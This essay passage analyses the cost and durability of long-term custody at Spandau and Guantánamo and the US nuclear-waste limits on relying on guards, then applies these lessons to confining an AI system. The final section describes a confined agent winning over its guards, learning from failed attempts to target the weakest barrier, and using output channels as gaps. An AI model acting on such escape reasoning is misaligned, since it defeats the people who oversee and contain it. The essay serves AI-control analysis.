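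Despite these failures, no prisoner escaped from Spandau. But if a confined agent could do harm with words alone, each note like those Speer smuggled out over his twenty years there would count as a breach.

### Why the four powers could not leave

The Western powers repeatedly proposed closing Spandau, moving Hess to a cheaper prison or letting him go, but the Soviet Union refused every time. Any of the four powers could block a change, and after the Soviets walked out of the bodies that governed Berlin in 1948, there was no higher authority to settle disagreements. Spandau had no procedure for parole, hospital visits or a prisoner's death. When Schirach needed an eye operation, Moscow had to approve the trip to hospital.

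Goda explains that the Western powers stayed at Spandau because abandoning it, or moving the prisoners out of Berlin, would have strengthened the Soviet case for pushing the Western armies out of the city. West Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and those armies were there under the same four-power agreements that governed the prison. The Soviets wanted Hitler's associates punished in full and would not give up the right to help guard them in the British sector. Greenwald suspected that the Soviets also valued a foothold in West Berlin and might have liked to keep the prison going even without prisoners.

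West German and West Berlin taxpayers met most of Spandau's running costs but had no vote in decisions about the prison. Britain's direct contribution in 1978 was about 8% of the known total. In 1988 a minister told Parliament that the German authorities had borne all the Western powers' costs (Hansard, 1988), although earlier ministers had said that Britain paid its own warders. Britain paid so little that it had little financial reason to make concessions to close the prison.

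This deadlock kept the guards in place through the Berlin blockade and four decades of the Cold War. It was an extreme version of committing to a rota in advance, since no government could permanently withdraw its soldiers on its own. But the powers also could not reduce the guard as the danger shrank. They had set the level of supervision in 1947 for seven men, several of them vigorous, and were still providing something like it for one man in his nineties.

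Ending the custody also took years of planning. In 1982 the powers agreed on what to do with Hess's body and decided to demolish the prison so that it could not become a shrine. After his suicide, British soldiers began breaking up the roof and windows with axes, and a contractor knocked down the rest despite threatening phone calls. Souvenir hunters offered the demolition crew up to 800 marks for a brick. The British buried the bricks at an air base.

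### What Guantánamo costs

The United States opened its prison at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002 to hold men captured in its war against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The number of prisoners peaked at 677 in 2003, and the last new prisoner arrived in 2008. *Guantánamo's "legal black hole" remains US headache* (Crawford, 2026) reported that fifteen remained in July 2026. The prison was still open that September, and *Guantanamo Bay now a 'geriatric prison' after nearly 25 years* (Brest, 2026) saw no end in sight without government intervention.

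*The Cost of Running Guantánamo Bay* (Rosenberg, 2019), a New York Times investigation, gives the best-known cost figure: more than $540 million for the year to September 2018, or about $13 million for each of 40 prisoners. Rosenberg started with the Pentagon's figure of $380 million for detention, courts, the parole board and construction, and added $108,000 for each of 1,800 troops. She based that rate on an admiral's estimate that removing 74 soldiers would save $8 million. These amounts add up to about $574 million, so the published total may be based on fewer troops or a lower rate. The total excludes classified spending, such as any by the CIA.

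The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Guantanamo Bay Detention Facility* (2022) gives newer figures for the prison's costs than the 2019 investigation, although The Star's *Guantanamo enters its 25th year* (2026), a republished New York Times article, calls that investigation the last study of those costs. The table groups the report's figures by purpose, in millions of dollars not adjusted for inflation.

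| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military pay | 135.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Task force operations | 40.5 | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| Courts and legal services | 50.8 | 44.7 | 64.4 |
| Construction and equipment | 69.9 | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| Base support, repairs and administration | 49.0 | 42.2 | 45.5 |
| Total | 345.9 | 235.1 | 275.7 |

Guantánamo held 35 prisoners in October 2022, so that year's total comes to $7.9 million per prisoner. Military pay and task force operations, the table's closest category to guarding, account for 56% of the total, or $4.4 million per prisoner. That category also includes people who don't guard prisoners, such as chaplains, librarians and the commanders who manage the soldiers' lives on the base. The courts account for 23% of the total.

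The costs of supplying the remote base are not listed separately. Cuba provides nothing, so the base makes its own fresh water and brings in nearly everything else by barge from Florida or by plane. Some of these costs are small. In 2018, the Pentagon chartered 52 flights for court hearings at $80,000 each way. If each flight was one-way, they cost about $4 million, less than 1% of the year's total.

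Guantánamo's isolation raises costs mainly by requiring more people. A civilian prison officer drives home after work, but the military has to house, feed and entertain its guards and provide their medical care. It also needs a large reserve because it can't call on outside forces for help. "I don't have the state police", a former warden, Colonel David Heath, told reporters when explaining the size of the force. Most of the troops stay for nine months, so filling 1,800 posts takes about 2,400 people a year. Building is also expensive, and the projected cost of a new prison for 15 men rose from $49 million to $88.5 million in five years.

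### Why the cost per prisoner rises

If a prison costs F a year before it holds anyone, and each prisoner adds v, the average cost for n prisoners is

F / n + v.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $200 million and each prisoner adds a cost v of $1 million. The average cost per prisoner is $2 million with 200 prisoners, $6 million with 40 and $14.3 million with 15. Releasing one of the last 15 would save only $1 million.

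For some years, almost all of Guantánamo's costs appeared to be fixed. The 2014 row below, from Carroll's fact-check *Obama* (2014), counts everyone held at some point that year.

| Year | Prisoners | Cost in 2018 dollars | Per prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 166 | $489 million | $2.9 million |
| 2014 | 155 | $421 million | $2.7 million |
| 2018 | 40 | $540 million | $13.5 million |
| 2022 | 35 | $237 million | $6.8 million |

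The Center for American Progress' *Guantanamo* (2013), a paper arguing for closure, estimated that transferring 84 prisoners the government had already cleared would save nearly $2 billion over ten years. That is about $2.4 million per prisoner per year, close to the average cost at the time, so the estimate seems to assume that each departure saves the full average cost. By the same reasoning, the departure of 126 men between 2013 and 2018 should have saved about $340 million a year, but the total annual cost rose by nearly $90 million.

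By January 2026 the military had moved Guantánamo's 15 remaining prisoners into one building and cut the staff to 800 soldiers and civilians, from more than 2,000 in 2019. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, estimated the cost at $44 million per prisoner by adjusting the 2018 total for inflation to $663 million and dividing it by 15. That estimate doesn't account for the staff cuts. If every cost fell in proportion to staffing, the figure would be about $18 million. If court costs stayed the same and all other costs fell in proportion, it would be about $24 million. These two figures are guesses too, but they reflect the smaller staff.

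Fixed costs at Guantánamo mattered most after most of the prisoners had left, while most of the buildings were still open. The ratio of staff to prisoners rose from about 14 to one in 2014 to at least 50 to one in 2019. Once the military closed buildings, staffing fell almost as fast as the number of prisoners, and the ratio was 53 to one in 2026. Part of the apparent drop in cost after 2018 may also reflect a difference in accounting, since Rosenberg estimated the cost of the troops herself and the 2022 figure came from the Pentagon.

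Guantánamo also has a separate operation for migrants awaiting deportation, which began in 2025 and whose detainees and staff should not be counted in these figures. Its costs depend even less than the prison's on how many people it holds. In August 2026 Senate staff found 445 people assigned to it and no migrants in detention, according to *Senate Report Criticizes Massive Spending on Guantánamo Bay Immigration Operation* (Delgado, 2026). By then it had cost more than $100 million and held about 850 men, most of them briefly.

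### How much of the cost came from danger

The federal "supermax" prison in Colorado spent $78,000 per prisoner in 2012, according to Rosenberg. After adjusting for inflation, a prisoner at Guantánamo cost about 160 times as much in 2018. The Colorado prison also holds international terrorists, so the danger prisoners pose cannot explain most of the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Guantánamo figure includes courts and construction, and the men accused of planning the September 11 attacks might cost more to hold than the average prisoner in Colorado. But even if they cost ten times as much, the Guantánamo figure would still be about 16 times higher.

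One detainee, Ahmed Ghailani, was moved from Guantánamo to New York, tried in federal court and sent to an ordinary federal prison. Congress has since restricted such transfers. The government chose Guantánamo partly because it seemed to lie beyond the reach of American courts, but Lawfare's *The Financial Costs of Guantanamo* argues that this advantage has virtually disappeared. The extra expense of holding detainees at a remote site is therefore largely the result of an old legal strategy.

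The courts are also expensive, because the CIA tortured several of the defendants before they reached Guantánamo and lawyers have spent years arguing over which evidence the torture rules out. No death-penalty case there had reached trial by January 2026. In 2017 the Navy shipped in a brain scanner so that defence experts could look for damage from torture, and a contractor had to travel to the base to maintain it.

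Many of the prisoners stayed at Guantánamo for political reasons. By October 2022 the government had judged that 20 of the 35 could safely go to another country under suitable security measures. The defence secretary notified Congress in September 2023 that 11 Yemenis would go to Oman, according to the Department of Defense, but they did not leave until January 2025 and were among the last to go. In June 2022, when there were 36 prisoners, the Department of Defense told Congress that having a very small number would make it easier to advise on closing the prison. Four years later there were 15, and the prison is still open.

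Some of the prisoners were dangerous. By October 2024 American intelligence suspected 97 of 739 former prisoners of returning to terrorism or insurgency, according to ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's intelligence agency counted another 140 as confirmed cases. Because governments had decided to release all of these people, better guards would not have changed the outcome, though better judgement about whom to release might have.

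At Spandau, too, most of the cost after 1966 had little to do with the danger Hess posed. A supporter might have tried to rescue him, and a free Hess could have become a figurehead for neo-Nazis, but an ordinary prison could have handled those risks for far less money. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of what it costs to guard a dangerous agent in a suitable place. They do show how a state can get stuck with an expensive form of supervision long after its own officials have stopped thinking it necessary. A company that confined an AI system could face a milder version of this problem if ending the confinement required the agreement of several regulators, each of which would be blamed for an accident but would not have to pay for the guards.

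### Escapes

None of the seven prisoners escaped from Spandau. Six were released and one died there. The figures for Guantánamo also account for everyone held there. The total was 779, according to a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In October 2024, ODNI counted 739 former prisoners, nine who had died at the base and one in prison in Kentucky. With the 30 men still at Guantánamo at the time, that makes 779.

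A record of no escapes is more reassuring the more custody it covers. The seven men at Spandau served about 113 prisoner-years in total. If each prisoner's hazard rate of escape had been 2.6% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of no escapes. At that rate, a man held for forty years would have about a 65% chance of getting out, so Spandau's record alone does not rule out quite poor security. Linear interpolation between the published prisoner counts gives roughly 5,000 prisoner-years for Guantánamo. With no escapes in that much custody, a rate above about 0.06% a year is unlikely. At 0.06% a year, a prisoner would have about a 6% chance of escaping in a century.

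As in ordinary prisons, the guards were only part of what prevented escape. Spandau had high walls and electrified wire. Guantánamo has razor wire and lies between the sea and a hostile country, so the location that adds so much to its cost also makes escape harder. Many of the prisoners also had reasons to wait for release. Speer and Schirach knew when they would go home, and most of the men at Guantánamo eventually left through negotiation.

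The remaining prisoners at Guantánamo were between 46 and 64 years old in January 2026. If the youngest stays there and lives to 85, the prison will need guards until about 2065, 63 years after it opened.

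## Nuclear waste rules that limit reliance on guards

Some radioactive waste will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. Regulators therefore had to decide how long the designers of a disposal site could count on it being guarded. In the United States, the main rules for buried waste set the limit at 100 years.

### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy that hardly pollutes if people handle it properly. In return, they required "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which people were unaccustomed. Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making.

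Vigilance and longevity can fail separately. Clinton prison lasted well over a century, but its officers stopped counting the prisoners. A careful agency can lose its budget after thirty years. Supporters of the molten-salt reactor, which Weinberg's laboratory developed, argue that it could make the bargain obsolete, but existing waste would still need looking after.

### The 100-year limits

Operators usually bury low-level waste, such as contaminated rubbish, filters and laboratory materials, in trenches near the surface. Section 61.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules requires a state or the federal government to own the land. After the site closes, the operator normally looks after it for five years and then hands control to the owner, who must keep people out and monitor the site. Nobody may rely on these institutional controls for more than 100 years after the handover.

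The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule for spent fuel, high-level waste and transuranic waste, which contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. Under its *Assurance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, active controls must continue for as long as practicable, but safety assessments may not rely on them after 100 years. The rule covers the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, but not sites that the NRC regulates. The *Active institutional controls* section for the plant repeats the 100-year limit, which was still in the Code in August 2026.

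The Code of Federal Regulations defines active control as controlling access, maintaining or repairing the site, cleaning up releases, or monitoring. Guarding the gate and pumping water out of a trench are both active controls. Suppose a site would contaminate a nearby well unless somebody kept pumping. Its designers must calculate the contamination from year 101 on as if the pumping had stopped. If the result is too high, they have to change the design, even if the owner promises to pump forever.

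In June, NRC (2026) proposed a major revision of its low-level waste rules that would let sites use their own safety analyses to accept a broader range of waste. The agency made no regulatory decisions at its public meeting on the proposal, according to NRC's *Public Meeting Summary EO 14300 Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal Proposed Rule* (2026). This section describes Section 61.59 as it stood before the proposal.

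### Why 100 years

The 100-year limit is a judgement. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1981) describes it as the "maximum time that governmental institutions should be relied on" for active controls. The agency had held four regional workshops in 1980 with states, industry and public interest groups, and found them particularly useful for settling such questions. The document does not estimate how often government agencies abandon their duties, so it supports having a limit better than choosing 100 years over 50 or 200.

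Some limit on reliance on guards is easy to justify with the breach formula. If guarding has a 0.1% chance of lapsing each year, the chance that it lapses at least once is about 10% in a century, 39% in 500 years and more than 99.9% in 10,000 years.

Money was another reason. In its 1982 final impact statement, NRC examined what would happen if sites continued past practice. Unstable waste would settle, the ground above it would sink, and rain would get into the trenches. In clay-like soil the water could collect there, and the owner would have to pump it out and treat it. NRC doubted that sites would collect enough money for this, because a site might close early. It also saw no assurance that owners would do the work on time, and warned that such maintenance tends to become "self-perpetuating".

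### What has to work when the guards are gone

NRC's rules require several passive barriers, which are safeguards that keep working when nobody attends to them. The site must be well drained and away from floodplains, active faults and minerals that somebody might dig for. Waste that is more radioactive must be in a form that keeps its shape underground, so that the cover does not sink. The most radioactive waste allowed in these trenches must also be buried at least five metres down or behind barriers designed to keep out accidental intruders for 500 years.

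The table shows how these requirements rise with the concentration of caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. The last column shows how long waste at the limit for its class would take to decay to the Class A limit.

| Class | Main requirement | Caesium-137 limit, curies per cubic metre | Time to reach the Class A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basic packaging, usually separate burial | 1 | None |
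| B | Stable form | 44 | About 165 years |
| C | Stable form, plus depth or a 500-year barrier | 4,600 | About 365 years |

For caesium, the 500-year barrier therefore outlasts most of the danger. Some other substances, such as iodine-129, will still be radioactive after the guards have gone and the barriers have decayed. NRC limits how much of these substances the waste may contain. Waste above the limits has to go to a deep repository unless NRC approves another site.

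The plan for such a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada relied on rock and metal to contain the waste. The Department of Energy (DOE 2025) describes tunnels at least 200 metres below the surface and 160 metres above the water table, with titanium shields to keep dripping water off corrosion-resistant packages. The government never built the repository, so part of the waste that exceeds the Class C limits is still at sites around the country. An NRC official quoted in Power Magazine says this waste is a small share of the country's low-level waste by volume but accounts for most of its radioactivity. The waste still needs guards until there is a permanent barrier, even though the rules don't allow relying on guards in the long run.

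Markers and records are less dependable than rock because they work only if people can read them and choose to heed them. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Passive institutional controls* lets the operators of the New Mexico repository claim that markers and records make intrusion less likely, but for no more than several hundred years. The operators may never assume that markers rule out intrusion.

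### The case for keeping watch

Many people would rather keep the waste where they can see it. Staff at a surface store can find a leaking container and replace it, and a later generation can move the waste if it invents a better method of disposal. A leak deep underground may go unnoticed and be very hard to repair. Nobody can wait 10,000 years to check a prediction about how a metal package will behave over that time. Waste in a guarded store can also still be buried later, whereas digging up buried waste could be dangerous and expensive.

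The EPA's rule accommodates part of this argument by requiring monitoring after disposal and a system from which most of the waste can still be removed for a reasonable period. Supporters of stewardship can also reply that weak institutions are a reason to build stronger ones, with their own funds and with laws that bind later owners.

NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) adopted general findings on the environmental effects of storing spent fuel after a reactor's licence ends, including if no repository ever opens. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *50 Years of Power* (2026) objects that NRC dismissed the loss of institutional controls in a footnote as "a remote and speculative occurrence". The committee argues the opposite, because the waste lasts 500,000 years or more and recorded history covers only a few thousand.

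NRC limits reliance on institutions to 100 years in one rule but disregards the possibility that they will fail in another, which is awkward. The first rule sets conditions for burying waste permanently, however, while the second describes the likely effects of storing it. People are also less likely to forget a yard full of casks than a grassy field over a trench. These differences make NRC's assumption reasonable for a century or two, but the committee has the better argument over hundreds of thousands of years.

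Storage is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure, while people look for a site or a better method. But it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Paying the guards for another year costs less than building a repository, and political deadlock can keep an arrangement going long after most of the parties want to end it, as it did at Spandau.

### Paying at the start or every year

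Most of the cost of a passive barrier comes at the start, while supervision costs money every year. In its 1982 statement, the NRC estimated both costs for a hypothetical site that accepted waste for 20 years. The table compares past practice with the rules the NRC adopted and with a stricter option that would have required a stable form for all waste. The after-care figures are cautious estimates for moderately permeable soil.

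| | Past practice | Adopted rules | All waste stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost compared with past practice | – | +$41 million | +$177 million |
| After-care, included in the total | $46 million | $36 million | $14 million |
| Yearly thyroid dose from a well at the boundary, in millirem | 1,500 | 4 | 3 |
| Dose to someone building a house there after 100 years, in millirem | 2,300 | 184 | 18 |

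Under past practice, more than 90% of the after-care money would have gone to the 100 years of institutional control. The adopted rules cut after-care costs by about $10 million, or $25 million if the site worked as planned, but raised the total cost because preparing the waste was expensive. NRC chose passive barriers despite the higher total cost because the predicted doses were much lower. It acknowledged that people would probably never receive the doses predicted for past practice, since the owner would fill holes and test the wells. But that protection would have depended on the owner continuing to pay. NRC rejected the strictest option mainly because hospitals and small laboratories would have had to pay a great deal to treat waste that was only slightly radioactive.

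An example with invented figures shows when the higher initial cost is worthwhile. A guarded store costs $5 million to build and $2 million a year, indefinitely, for guards and repairs. A burial site with good barriers costs $60 million to build and $200,000 a year for monitoring, which stops after a century. A release would cause $500 million in harm. Its probability is 0.2% a year at the store and 0.02% a year at the burial site. The table gives present values in millions of dollars.

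| | Store, 3% discount rate | Burial, 3% | Store, 5% | Burial, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and running costs | 72 | 66 | 45 | 64 |
| Expected harm | 31 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 103 | 70 | 64 | 66 |

At a discount rate of 3%, burial is much better, mostly because the example assumes it is ten times safer. At 5%, the two options cost about the same. If the harm is ignored, the store becomes more expensive than burial after 31 years without discounting, after 84 years at 3%, and never at 5%. A hazard that will last only a few decades may therefore not justify an expensive barrier unless the barrier is also much safer.

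These present values assume that somebody sets the money aside and nobody spends it on something else. NRC's rules require a binding arrangement to fund the control period, with periodic reviews to keep up with inflation. The fund for the guarded store would have to last as long as the waste does, so paying in advance does not remove the dependence on institutions.

### Waste does not look for a way out

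The NRC's doubts about how long governments can keep up a task concern guards and budgets, so they also apply to confining an agent. If anything, 100 years is too long to rely on guards whom the agent can win over. The NRC's method of not counting on guards after a certain date is also useful. A company could require its confinement to hold for a month with nobody on duty, and still keep somebody on duty every night.

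Passive barriers are harder to apply to a confined agent. Engineers can estimate how fast water corrodes a metal package because water does not adapt to the barrier. An agent can learn from failed attempts and concentrate on the weakest point, so an estimate based on random wear would be far too optimistic. The NRC designed its barriers for people who dig by accident, such as farmers and house builders, and conceded in 1981 that deliberate intrusion "cannot reasonably be protected against". A capable agent that wants to get out is closer to the deliberate intruder.

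Another difference is that nuclear waste becomes less dangerous over time. After a century, only about a tenth of the caesium-137 in a trench is left, so the barriers can weaken too. An AI system may instead become more dangerous if faster computers or new weaknesses to exploit become available.

Buried waste also doesn't have to do any work, whereas the company's AI system is useful only if its work gets out, and every channel that carries the work is a gap in the barrier. Sealing the system off completely would make it as safe as the barrier allows, but also worthless. However, the company can delete the system if it still controls every copy, while nobody can simply switch off plutonium. A company that could delete its system but keeps it running is therefore choosing to keep paying for the guards.
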